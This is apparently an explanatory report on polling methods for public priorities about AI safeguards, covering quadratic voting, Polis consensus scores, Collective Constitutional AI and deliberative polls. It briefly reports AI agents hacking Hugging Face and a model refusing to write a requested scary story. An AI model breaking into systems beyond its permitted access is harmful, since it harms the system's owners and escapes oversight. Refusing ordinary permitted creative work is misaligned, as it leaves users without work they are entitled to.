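If a survey asks people to pick the most and least important of four safeguards, each person's two picks settle five of the six possible pairs. Suppose the four are outside testing, published results, an off switch, and a right to deal with a human. Someone who picks outside testing as most important and the right to a human as least important has ranked outside testing above the other three, and has ranked published results and the off switch above the right to a human. Only the order of published results and the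 off switch remains unknown.

Seven safeguards can be shown in seven sets of four, so that each safeguard appears four times and each pair appears together twice. The respondent makes two picks per set, or 14 in all. Asking about every pair separately would take 21 questions and show each pair only once.

The simplest score for a safeguard is the number of times people picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important, all divided by the number of times it appeared. If 1,000 respondents each see a safeguard four times, it appears 4,000 times. If they pick it as most important 1,800 times and least important 200 times, its score is 1,600 / 4,000, or 0.4. Scores range from −1, if everyone picks it as least important every time, to 1, if everyone picks it as most important every time.

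This method avoids the main problem with ratings, because a respondent can't put every safeguard at the top. It also removes differences in how people use a scale, since someone who never gives a 5 makes the same number of picks as someone who gives only 5s.

However, if every safeguard appears equally often, the scores add up to zero, so seven excellent safeguards and seven terrible ones could get the same scores. Someone who picks the power to block a release as least important may strongly oppose it or may only consider the other three more urgent. Also asking which safeguards the respondent would rather not have at all would separate these two groups.

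### Votes that get more expensive

Unlike these methods, quadratic voting directly measures how much more one safeguard matters to a person than another. Each respondent gets a budget of credits, usually 100, and spends it on votes for or against the options. Casting v votes on one option takes v² credits. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and five take 25, so 100 credits are enough for ten votes on a single safeguard or five votes on each of four.

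The rising price encourages people to spread their votes in proportion to how much they care. The first vote on a safeguard costs 1 credit, the second costs 3 more, the third costs 5 more, and the tenth costs 19 more. People should keep buying votes on a safeguard until the next one isn't worth its price. Someone who cares twice as much about outside testing as about an off switch, and not at all about anything else, would ideally buy 8.9 votes for testing and 4.5 for the switch. If every vote cost 1 credit, the same person would do best to put all 100 votes on testing, and the pollster wouldn't learn that they also care about the off switch.

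Three invented respondents show how this works with whole votes:

| Respondent | Outside testing | Published results | Off switch | Power to block | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares equally about all four | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Cares most about testing, then the off switch | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 97 |
| Cares only about stopping the power to block | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 100 |
| Total | 14 | 5 | 9 | −5 | |

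One person supports the power to block and one opposes it, but the total is negative because the opponent cares more. The same thing can happen when supporters are a large majority. In the earlier example of ten respondents, eight strongly supported the blocking power and two strongly opposed it. If the eight supporters each cast two votes for it and the two opponents use their whole budgets to cast ten votes each against it, the total is 16 votes for and 20 against.

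Experiments suggest that quadratic voting measures strength of feeling better than ratings do. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned people to answer questions about public policy either by quadratic voting or on an ordinary rating scale. They found initial evidence that quadratic voting showed the views of the most strongly motivated respondents more clearly. This finding calls for some caution because the questionnaires came from a company that promoted quadratic voting.

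A better test is whether answers match what people do when something is at stake. Cheng, Li and colleagues ran two randomised experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for *"I can show what I really like."* (2021). In one, they compared people's answers about social causes with their donations. Answers from quadratic voting matched behaviour more closely than ratings did, provided that respondents had enough credits to express themselves. Neither study concerned AI safeguards, and a donation to a cause is easier to measure than a desire for a safety test.

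Quadratic voting is also harder for respondents. They need a screen that calculates how many credits their votes use, and many will need a practice question. They may also vote tactically, such as by saving credits on a safeguard they expect to win anyway, which would make a very popular safeguard look unimportant. Because everyone gets the same number of credits, the votes are better evidence of how each person ranks the safeguards than of who cares most about AI.

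For a long list, a pollster could use best-worst scaling to find the leading safeguards, then quadratic voting to measure how much more important respondents consider some of them than others. Respondents can divide their voting credits among four or five options much more easily than among 50.

### What separate pairs can't show

Pairwise comparisons remain popular because they are easy to answer. But *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooled comparisons can't distinguish a public with no common pattern of opinion from one split into two opposing camps.

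Their example, applied to safeguards, has two populations of people who rank outside testing, published results and an off switch. In the first, all six rankings are equally common. In the second, half of the people rank outside testing first, published results second and the off switch last, and the other half rank them in reverse order.

| Question | Evenly mixed population | Divided population |
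|---|---|---|
| Outside testing or published results? | 50% to 50% | 50% to 50% |
| Outside testing or off switch? | 50% to 50% | 50% to 50% |
| Published results or off switch? | 50% to 50% | 50% to 50% |
| Which of the three comes first? | 33%, 33%, 33% | Testing 50%, results 0%, switch 50% |

Every pairwise result is a tie in both populations. A larger sample wouldn't distinguish them, because the true percentages are identical. Only the last question shows that the second population is divided and that nobody in it puts published results first.

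Three options are necessary because the pooled answers about pairs don't show who gave which answers. They show that half of the people prefer outside testing to published results and that half prefer it to the off switch, but not whether these are the same people. In the divided population the two halves are the same people, while in the mixed population they overlap only partly. A person who ranks outside testing first out of three must prefer it to both of the others, so the three-way question measures the overlap.

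The mathematics confirms this for a standard measure of disagreement, the variance of a safeguard's rank. It is zero if everyone puts the safeguard in the same place and grows as people's rankings diverge. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that the variance for a safeguard a is

Σ p(a beats b) × (1 − p(a beats b)) + Σ [p(a beats b and c) − p(a beats b) × p(a beats c)].

The first sum covers every other safeguard b, and the second covers every ordered pair of other safeguards b and c. The second sum includes the share who prefer a to both b and c, which cannot be calculated from separate pairwise percentages. With three safeguards and a tie in every pair, the formula reduces to twice the share who rank a first. For outside testing, this is 0.67 in the mixed population and 1 in the divided one. For published results, it is 0.67 in the mixed population and 0 in the divided one, where everyone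 ranks them second.

A pollster can get around the problem without asking anyone a three-way question. Two comparisons are enough if the same person answers both. The respondent first chooses between two safeguards, then between the winner and the third, and the pollster records the final winner. Ouaguenouni and colleagues show that no method can get this information with less work per respondent.

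The number of respondents needed is a bigger obstacle. Their formula gives a number large enough to estimate every three-way result to within 5 points with 95% confidence. Ten safeguards make 120 possible groups of three, and if each person judges only one group, the formula gives about 230,000 people. With four safeguards, it gives about 4,900. If each person instead ranks all four, which covers every group of three, around 1,200 people are enough. That is the size of an ordinary poll, so a pollster with a short list of safeguards can realistically look for opposing camps.

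Pairwise comparisons are sometimes enough if the analyst knows something else about people's preferences. For example, the options may lie along a line, with people liking an option less the further it is from their favourite. Or each option may have a fixed level of appeal, with individual rankings varying around it at random. In either case, the pairwise results determine all the other results.

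But in the example, the two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions. If published results lie between the other two safeguards on a line, three ties can only come from the divided population. If each safeguard has a fixed level of appeal, three ties mean equal appeal and therefore the evenly mixed population. Whether the analyst finds two camps depends on which assumption they make, and they can't use the data to show that it is wrong. Software for pairwise comparisons often assumes fixed levels of appeal, so analysts who use it can miss a division.

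Three-way results are also incomplete. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that two populations can have the same results for all groups of options up to any given size and still differ on groups one option larger. Asking respondents to rank a short list in full avoids this problem but takes more effort from each of them.

### How many people bring up AI themselves

All of these methods start with a list, so they measure priorities only among the safeguards on it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, object that pairwise choices leave out people's reasons, the strength of their preferences and any wishes nobody asked about. They analysed descriptions of how an AI model should behave that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave in their own words.

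Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers, and no other value appeared in more than a quarter. Some people asked for guardrails on what a model will say or do, while others rejected them. The answers averaged only 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, not everything people would have supported. They also concern how chatbots behave more than safeguards such as outside testing. The results still differ sharply from agreement ratings, which would probably have been high for nearly all of the same values.

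The contrast is even greater for AI as a political issue. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind, and pollsters usually measure it by asking people to name the country's most important problem without showing them a list. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* figures from autumn 2026, 1% named the advancement of computers and technology, the category closest to AI, while 26% named the government and 17% the cost of living. These answers came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, so even a widely reported incident hadn't made AI a leading concern.

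AI also ranks low on other survey questions. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) asked registered voters to name the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss. The economy came first with 29%, and fewer than 4% named AI. When AP-NORC (2025) let people name up to five problems for the government to work on, AI didn't make the top ten, though that poll is a year old. AI does little better when people choose from a list. In a July poll for the news outlet Puck (2026), voters picked their top two issues from 16, and 4% picked AI, compared with 45% for the cost of living.

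Few people consider AI the country's biggest problem, but support for safeguards is broad when pollsters ask about AI directly. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, eight in ten adults called human control highly important.

The support may still be sincere. Few people would name aviation safety as the country's most important problem either, but most would object if airlines stopped inspecting their planes. Some concern about AI may also be counted under other answers. A truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders said his main worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own. If asked for the most important problem, someone like him might well say "jobs", and the pollster would count that as an economic answer.

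Low salience affects what politicians are likely to do. If almost nobody chooses a candidate because of AI, a member of Congress who votes against a popular testing requirement will probably lose little support over it. A small group that cares intensely, such as safety campaigners or companies that would have to pay for the tests, can then have more influence than a large majority that doesn't.

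These questions measure the importance of AI relative to inflation or immigration, so a pollster can't use them to rank the safeguards. The pollster could instead ask an open question such as "What, if anything, should AI companies have to do before they release a powerful system?" This question would have to come before any list of safeguards, because people who have just read about off switches will think of them.

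## How can strong minority objections be found and given weight?

Researchers can find strong objections in a survey by counting the people who strongly object, checking whether they are concentrated in particular groups, and asking for their reasons. Some scoring methods also give objections weight by ranking a safeguard lower when one group rejects it. These rankings depend heavily on how the analyst groups people, and no formula can determine how much a minority's objection should count.

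### A lukewarm majority and an intense minority

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked what should happen when most people mildly prefer a policy and a minority strongly opposes it. A majority vote does not address this intensity problem, because it counts mild and strong preferences equally.

*The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) illustrates the problem with two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of them have only a mild preference, but the fourth, Mr. Smith, is too tired to concentrate on bridge. Most friends would presumably give way to him because they know him and can see that he is tired. A government choosing AI safeguards for millions of people doesn't have that kind of knowledge. If it gave extra influence to anyone who claimed to feel strongly, people would also have a reason to exaggerate.

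Dahl concluded that neither American courts' power to strike down laws nor the equal representation of states in the Senate solves the intensity problem. Notes on the book at adambrown.info quote his conclusion: "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules." The Senate, for example, gives extra weight to people in small states regardless of how strongly they feel. A veto for strong objectors to AI safeguards would have a similar flaw, because it would protect people whom a badly designed safeguard might harm, but also people who simply don't want their employer to pay for safety tests.

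The intensity of an objection is hard even to measure in a survey. A "strongly disagree" rating shows how firmly someone rejects a statement, but not how much they stand to lose. Someone who generally dislikes regulation and someone whose business would close can give the same answer. Quadratic voting can't show who has more at stake either.

### Three ways to define a minority

Pollsters usually look for minorities among demographic groups, such as age groups or religions, because they already have that data, but people within these groups rarely all agree. For example, the AI Policy Institute found lower support for safeguards among young voters by comparing age groups.

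An opinion group is a set of people who answer many questions alike, whatever their age or income. For instance, people who distrust government might reject both a federal veto and government testing. A table that breaks down results by age or sex could fail to show this group at all.

A minority can also consist of the people most exposed to harm from AI, such as those whose welfare benefits depend on an automated decision, or from the safeguard itself, such as owners of small software companies who would have to pay for an audit. Members of such a minority may differ in age and politics and agree about little besides their objection.

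Ordinary polls are particularly bad at finding exposed minorities. If 2% of adults are in the relevant situation, a sample of 1,000 includes about 20 of them, so the margin of error for their answers is about 22 percentage points. Recruiting 400 of them separately would reduce it to about 5 points. In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) reviewed ten public participation experiments that OpenAI had funded with $100,000 each. They found that only one, Inclusive AI, specifically targeted groups that representative samples tend to neglect. It worked with people with disabilities in the United States and people from the Global South.

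### Group-aware consensus, step by step

Group-aware consensus is a score that multiplies a statement's agreement rates across opinion groups, so that one dissenting group pulls it down. It comes from Polis, free software for large online consultations. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software calculates the score:

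1. It records each agreement as 1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0. Few people vote on every statement, so it fills the gaps with the statement's average vote. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. It places the participants on a two-dimensional map, using a standard technique called principal components analysis to find the directions in which their votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
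3. It divides the map into opinion groups with k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest of several centres. It tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates people best.
4. It estimates each group's agreement rate as (1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted). The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate, pulling it towards one half when there are few votes. If a group's only two voters both agree, its rate is 3/4 instead of 100%.
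5. It multiplies the groups' agreement rates together.

Suppose 100 people vote on several safeguards and fall into two groups, one of 80 and one of 20. The table gives the scores without smoothing and the max-min agreement, which is the agreement rate in the group that agrees least.

| Safeguard | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
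| Divisive | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Equally popular in both groups | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Very popular in one group only | 95% | 50% | 86% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Moderately popular in both groups | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |

An ordinary poll would show 80% agreement for both of the first two safeguards, but their group-aware consensus scores are 0.19 and 0.64. Smoothing changes these to 0.21 and 0.61, because the smaller group has only 20 votes.

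The two scores rank the safeguards in the last two rows in opposite order. Group-aware consensus gives a higher score to the safeguard that is very popular in one group, because high agreement there partly makes up for lower agreement elsewhere. Max-min agreement counts only the least favourable group, so the moderately popular safeguard scores higher.

The same arithmetic works with groups that a pollster defines in advance. In the Maryland survey, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted a government test for AI that makes important decisions, which gives a score of 0.68. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said that AI was developing too fast, which gives 0.41.

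Neither score measures how strongly people object. Polis has no "strongly disagree" option, and a pass lowers the agreement rate as much as a disagreement does. The 20% agreement in the first row could mean the other 80% of the small group objected strongly or had no opinion. An analyst looking for objections should therefore also report the disagreement rate in each group.

### Max-min agreement in practice

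Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used max-min agreement to write guidelines for AI assistants. Their project was one of the ten that OpenAI funded. The guidelines covered medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. For each subject, 200 to 300 Americans read about the issue, wrote responses and voted on each other's. The researchers selected the responses with the highest minimum agreement across demographic groups and used GPT-4 to turn them into draft rules. Experts and a new sample of the public then suggested changes, and about 1,000 more people judged the result. Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

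| Guidelines | Overall support | Support in the least favourable demographic group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% |

The vaccine guidelines had at least 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans, which is impressive for such a divisive subject. But support was broken down only by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. If the 22% who didn't support the guidelines were mostly people who distrust doctors, these figures wouldn't show it unless such people were also concentrated in one of the demographic groups.

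Max-min agreement is also sensitive to chance, because it depends on the lowest of many estimates. If 20 separate groups of 100 people were each drawn from a population in which exactly 78% support a policy, the lowest of the 20 results would be about 70% on average, even though support is the same in every population. Konya and colleagues' groups overlapped and many were larger, so chance would have had less effect on their results, but it could still explain part of the five- or six-point gaps in the table.

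### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known use of group-aware consensus in AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic was already training its chatbot Claude with a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, an AI model uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better, and these judgements shape the chatbot's behaviour. The experiment tested whether the public could write the list.

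The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot tests without this filter had produced poor data. The results therefore leave out the views of people who had paid no attention to the technology.

The participants started with 21 example statements from the researchers, added 1,127 of their own and cast 38,252 votes. That is about 38 votes each by simple division, though the paper gives an average of 34. Moderation left 275 statements. Polis found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Group-aware consensus scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

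To choose the principles, the researchers went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 instructions to the model. The cut-off therefore depended on the length of Anthropic's constitution, not on how much agreement a principle ought to have. If that constitution had been half as long, many of the principles on the public list would have been left out.

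The scores were also less precise than their three decimal places suggest. If votes were spread evenly across statements, each statement got about 140, including roughly 50 from the smaller group. An 85% agreement rate among 50 people has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the scores can't reliably separate many statements just above the cut-off from those just below it.

Some statements were left out because few people liked them, including the proposals that AI should have emotions and that it should be an ordained minister. Others were left out because the opinion groups disagreed about them. One of these said that AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and another said that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

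The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The two lists shared about half of their ideas, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, age and race. It was slightly worse at reflecting the political opinions of every group from very conservative to very liberal, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

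When people vote on principles without seeing their effects, the principles can have effects they didn't intend. The public's list included an instruction to choose the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that list refused, while the other model wrote one. Very few of the people who wanted AI not to be scary were probably thinking of ghost stories.

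The experiment's principles concerned how a chatbot should talk, not safeguards such as outside testing, and its models are now several generations old. It still shows that a company can turn a public vote into a working system, and that the company makes many choices in doing so.

### The same votes in different groups

The divisive safeguard described earlier has 80% overall agreement and scores 0.19. Of the 100 people, 20 don't agree with it, four in the large group and 16 in the small one. If the software instead split the same people into two groups of 50, with ten of those 20 in each, agreement would be 80% in both groups and the score would rise to 0.64, even though nobody had changed their vote.

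The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, writes in *Opinion Group* that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups. It also describes the clustering method k-means as "very limited in the kinds of patterns it can find", though predictable and easy to interpret. Polis also loses information before clustering, when it maps votes onto two dimensions. When Taiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber in 2015, the map captured about 28% of the variation in people's votes, by Small and colleagues' figures. These dimensions separated supporters and opponents of Uber, and the consultation found that both sides wanted drivers to have liability insurance. But any smaller division that lay mostly in the other 72% would have been hard to see on the map.

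Scoring agreement by opinion group can miss a scattered minority. People who strongly object to an off switch but otherwise vote like everyone else won't form their own group, so their objection slightly lowers the agreement rate in every group and is scored as ordinary disagreement. The groups also depend on which statements the survey includes. If 40 statements are about free speech and two are about off switches, the groups will differ mainly on free speech.

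The number of groups affects the score even when agreement is the same in every group. A safeguard with 80% agreement in each group scores 0.64 with two groups, 0.51 with three and 0.33 with five. If agreement is equal across groups, meeting a cut-off of 0.723 requires about 85% agreement in each of two groups, but about 94% in each of five. Taking the square root of a score for two groups, or the fifth root for five, makes the scores easier to compare.

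A very small group can greatly affect the score, because each group's agreement rate counts equally in the product. Suppose 90 of the 96 people in one group agree with a safeguard and all four people in another group reject it. Overall agreement is 90%, but the smoothed score is only 0.15. In a consultation that anyone can join, a few organised opponents could try to create such a group. That is much harder if the researchers choose participants at random.

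An analyst could reduce this power by weighting each group by its size. In the example with groups of 80 and 20, that means raising their agreement rates to the powers 0.8 and 0.2 before multiplying. The divisive safeguard then scores 0.70 and the equally popular one 0.80. The minority's dissent still lowers the score but no longer acts as a veto. Choosing between 0.19 and 0.70 means deciding how much power a minority should have, and a larger sample wouldn't help with that decision.

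Both scores also give more protection to minorities that want to stop something than to minorities that need something. Suppose that ten people out of 100 can't use chatbots because of a disability, and all ten want a right to deal with a human. Of the other 90, 40% agree and 60% pass because the issue doesn't affect them. Group-aware consensus is 0.40, although nobody objects. A safeguard that 65% of each group supports and 35% opposes scores higher, at 0.42. The gap is wider under max-min agreement, at 0.40 against 0.65. Small and colleagues recognised part of this problem in 2021 and planned to let participants mark a statement as important to them.

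### Is consensus the right goal?

Moats and Ganguly object to the assumption that public participation should end in consensus. Most of the ten OpenAI-funded projects collected statements, had people vote on them and looked for those with broad support. One team had a chatbot repeatedly ask people for the reasons behind their views until it reached values that left and right could share. Moats and Ganguly doubt that such values are much use. Republicans and Democrats might both endorse the wisdom of elders, for example, but still leave open what a chatbot should do.

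People also agree more readily with vaguely worded safeguards than with specific ones, so a company that adopted only the top-scoring statements could end up with platitudes and no position on the questions that most need a decision.

The Recursive Public project was led by the think tank Chatham House and the Taiwanese participation group vTaiwan. According to Moats and Ganguly, the team thought that too much emphasis on consensus could conceal the variety of opinions, so it used language models to group statements by theme and displayed them all on a map. Members of vTaiwan treat such results as a starting point for negotiations in person. This approach keeps objections visible, but people still have to negotiate which safeguard to adopt.

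Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process doesn't directly handle issues that require a decision but have no consensus. For these, they suggest using a simple count of supporters, or using max-min agreement only during the discussion, to show people what they have in common. OpenAI also accepted part of the criticism, saying in its response to the projects that participation was "not just about siding with the majority" (quoted by Moats and Ganguly).

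In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) criticises Collective Constitutional AI as "a kind of rule by the majority" because the principles that most participants chose would govern the model for everyone, including users who disagreed with them. Caputo points out that the two opinion groups strongly disagreed about whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and whether it should put the common good ahead of individual rights.

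The selection rule partly addresses this criticism. Since no agreement rate can exceed 100%, a statement could reach 0.723 only if at least 72% of *each* group agreed. Neither of Caputo's two examples is among the 75 principles, so the larger group didn't impose its view on those questions. In this respect, the method protected the smaller group much more than a majority vote would have.

But Caputo is right that dissenters had to live with the result. Up to 28% of a group could have disagreed with or passed on a principle that was adopted. Huang and colleagues didn't break down the votes by demographic group, citing privacy and the risk of claiming to speak for particular communities, so the paper can't show whether any principle was unpopular among, say, people on low incomes. Caputo suggests considering whether people should be able to set some of their own AI's values. That could work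 for a chatbot's tone or opinions, but not for most safeguards, because a dangerous system is either released or not, and everyone shares the consequences.

Leaving out a divisive statement isn't neutral. If the public can't agree on whether the government may block a release, and a company therefore makes no commitment, the company keeps the power to decide. Collective Constitutional AI left the balancing of conflicting principles to the model. Publishing the divisive statements with each group's votes would at least show which questions the process had left to others.

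### When disagreement fits no group

*Are we chasing ghosts* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) presents a test of whether disagreement comes from differences between groups. The data were people's ratings of online comments and chatbot replies for toxicity or hate speech, but the same question applies to surveys of safeguards.

One method first measures how far a second peak in the ratings stands out. The measure is 0 if the ratings have a single peak and can reach 1 if two separate peaks are equally high. The next step is to check whether the separate peaks disappear within groups. In a simulated example, the measure is 0.62 for all raters, but 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, so much of the split is between the sexes. To rule out chance, the method compares such results with those from randomly chosen groups of the same size.

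In datasets with only about five or six ratings per comment, some comments remained polarised however the researchers divided the raters. In two datasets with at least 69 ratings per comment, they could always find some group that wasn't split. This is weak evidence that the grouping explains the disagreement, because anyone who tries enough groupings will eventually find one that seems to. A pollster should therefore name the groups to be tested before looking at the answers.

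Opposite effects can also cancel out. Suppose women support one safeguard and men oppose it, while the reverse is true of another. If an analyst pools the ratings of the two safeguards, men and women look equally divided. Each safeguard needs its own test, because an average rating for "AI safety" as a whole could hide objections to every measure.

Race and gender helped to explain disagreement in several of the datasets. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found that estimates improved little beyond 20 raters per comment. That figure shouldn't guide the size of an opinion poll, because they were looking for patterns across hundreds or thousands of comments, while a pollster wants to know about one safeguard. A poll of 20 people would include only about two members of a 10% minority.

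Their measure is no better than the indices of agreement at finding strong objectors. Among the four invented safeguards discussed earlier, it gives C and D the same score, 0.5, although D has strong objectors and C has none. B has twice as many strong objectors as D but scores 0.25.

### Why people object

None of these scores shows *why* people object. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a 2023 survey in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked people for their reasons. The statement, from the Center for AI Safety, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Of 1,101 Americans, 342 disagreed. The researchers sorted these respondents' explanations into themes, and one explanation could fit several.

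| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI will bring benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of these people weren't opposed to AI safeguards. Some objected only to the comparison; one commented that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Others rejected the idea of extinction but wanted AI to be carefully monitored. Counting all 342 as opponents of AI safety would be badly wrong, and a group-aware score would have the same flaw because it uses only the votes.

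The reasons also differed by age. Among younger dissenters, 43.3% said other problems were more important, often naming climate change, compared with 27.8% of older dissenters. The researchers hadn't predicted this difference and said a larger study should confirm it. If it is real, two age groups with the same level of disagreement could need different responses.

Reasons can suggest how to change a safeguard. A deadline for the government's decision might satisfy someone who opposes a government veto because it would delay medical software, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the government has no right to interfere. The answers "not yet" and "not capable" depend on what AI can do, and it can do far more now than in 2023, so the percentages are probably out of date.

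Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know the true reasons for their opinions, and that someone might keep objecting even after their stated reason is rebutted. The study's sample came from an online panel and wasn't weighted to match the population. It also included people who only somewhat disagreed, so strong objectors' reasons could differ. Still, the study needed only one additional open-ended question, which any pollster could copy.

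### How to report dissent

A pollster who wants to give minority objections a fair hearing could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the groups in advance.** Before collecting answers, list the demographic groups to compare and the people who have most to lose with or without each safeguard. Recruit extra respondents from any group that would otherwise be too small.
2. **Ask what is at stake.** Ask whether the safeguard would affect the respondent personally, and ask everyone who objects to explain why and what change, if any, would make it acceptable.
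3. **Break the answers down by group.** Publish the full percentages for each group as well as for the whole sample, with the number of respondents in each.
4. **Look for opinion groups in several ways.** Repeat the clustering with different numbers of groups, and leave out the safeguard being scored so that votes on it don't help to define the groups. Report the range of scores instead of the most convenient one.
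5. **Report scattered objectors too.** If strong objectors fit no group, give their number and reasons anyway. They have as much right to object as people who happen to resemble one another.
6. **List what the scoring left out.** Publish the popular but divisive safeguards next to those with broad support, and state who will decide if nobody adopts them.

In a report on a hypothetical survey of 1,000 adults and 200 separately recruited owners of small software companies, the entry for one safeguard might read: "Among adults, 78% support government power to block a release, 15% oppose it, and 7% have no opinion. The 6% who strongly oppose it (margin of error 1.5 points) are spread evenly across age groups and parties. Among the owners, 30% strongly oppose it (margin of error 6 points). These owners most often cite the cost of delays, and half of them would accept the safeguard if small, low-risk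 systems were exempt."

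## Do the ratings change when people learn more and discuss?

Ratings often change when people learn about a proposal and discuss it, but some barely move. At a 2025 forum on AI glasses, opposition to glasses that decide for themselves what to record rose by 18 percentage points, while the mean rating for glasses that ask permission first stayed at 5.6 out of 10. Discussion doesn't reliably produce agreement. At a large forum in 2022, opinions became more spread out on 28 of 71 questions.

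Most of this evidence is about chatbots, AI agents and consumer products, so it is only indirectly relevant to safeguards such as outside testing or an off switch.

### How a deliberative poll works

Because people often answer ordinary polls with opinions formed on the spot, a deliberative poll tries to find out what they would think with more time and information. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first such poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). It has seven parts, each of which guards against a different error:

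1. The organisers invite a random sample of the public, so campaigners can't flood the event.
2. Participants answer a survey before they see any material. Without this baseline, the organisers could mistake an opinion people already held for an effect of the event.
3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which outside advisers have checked. This makes it less likely that people rate a proposal they have misunderstood or heard only one side of.
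4. They discuss the proposals in small groups with randomly assigned members, so people can't talk only to those who already agree with them. On Stanford University's online platform, a group has 5 to 12 members. Software limits each turn to 45 seconds and encourages quiet members to speak, which stops a few talkative people from dominating.
5. The groups put questions to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Participants can check claims that nobody in their group could settle, and no single expert has the last word.
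6. Participants answer the survey again with the same wording, so a rewritten question can't explain a change.
7. A control group answers both surveys but does nothing else. If its ratings change too, the cause must lie outside the event, for example in the news or in answering the same question twice.

The effect of the event is the change among participants minus the change in the control group. If support rises from 60% to 72% among participants and from 60% to 65% in the control group, the effect is 12 minus 5, or 7 percentage points.

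This comparison can't separate the effect of discussion from that of reading and thinking. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured opinions on public policy at three points, including just before and just after a group discussion. In the control condition, people's opinions shifted by an average of 0.24 points on a seven-point scale before the discussion and 0.70 points during it. When an AI system guided their reflection beforehand, the shifts were 0.42 points before the discussion and 0.55 points during it. Some of the change attributed to discussion may therefore come from thinking carefully about a subject for the first time.

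### AI glasses, before and after

In June 2026, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, published detailed results from a forum it had run with Meta the previous November. The 319 American participants rated proposals about AI glasses from 0 to 10. The table shows some of their ratings before and after the event. The remaining respondents gave ratings in the middle of the scale.

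| Proposal | Mean | Support | Oppose | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user controls when the glasses process and record | 7.9 → 8.6 | 73% → 86% | 9% → 3% | 10% → 2% |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people use them there | 6.5 → 7.8 | 63% → 80% | 21% → 9% | 7% → 2% |
| People decide for themselves how to use them in public | 6.8 → 7.1 | 59% → 68% | 19% → 18% | 11% → 2% |
| The glasses choose what to record but ask permission first | 5.6 → 5.6 | 41% → 46% | 29% → 33% | 15% → 4% |
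| Governments decide how people use them in public | 4.1 → 4.3 | 32% → 39% | 49% → 46% | 11% → 3% |
| No rules govern their use in public | 4.2 → 3.2 | 36% → 24% | 48% → 65% | 8% → 0% |
| The glasses are always processing and decide when to record | 3.1 → 2.4 | 18% → 16% | 55% → 73% | 13% → 4% |

Some of the increases in support came from people who had started without an opinion. Support for letting people decide for themselves in public rose by 9 points, but only from 66% to 69% among those who gave an opinion, and the small change in the mean could be due to chance. A company that quoted the 9 points would exaggerate how much the discussion persuaded people.

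By contrast, opposition to glasses that start recording by themselves rose from 63% to 76%, even counting only people with an opinion. The mean rating for having no rules in public also fell by a full point, which is a large change for a single event.

The lab's report compares participants with the control group before the forum and finds them similar on all but two proposals. But it doesn't give the control group's ratings after the forum, so readers can't subtract the change that would have happened anyway. The largest changes are probably too big to come entirely from repeating the survey, but the smaller ones might.

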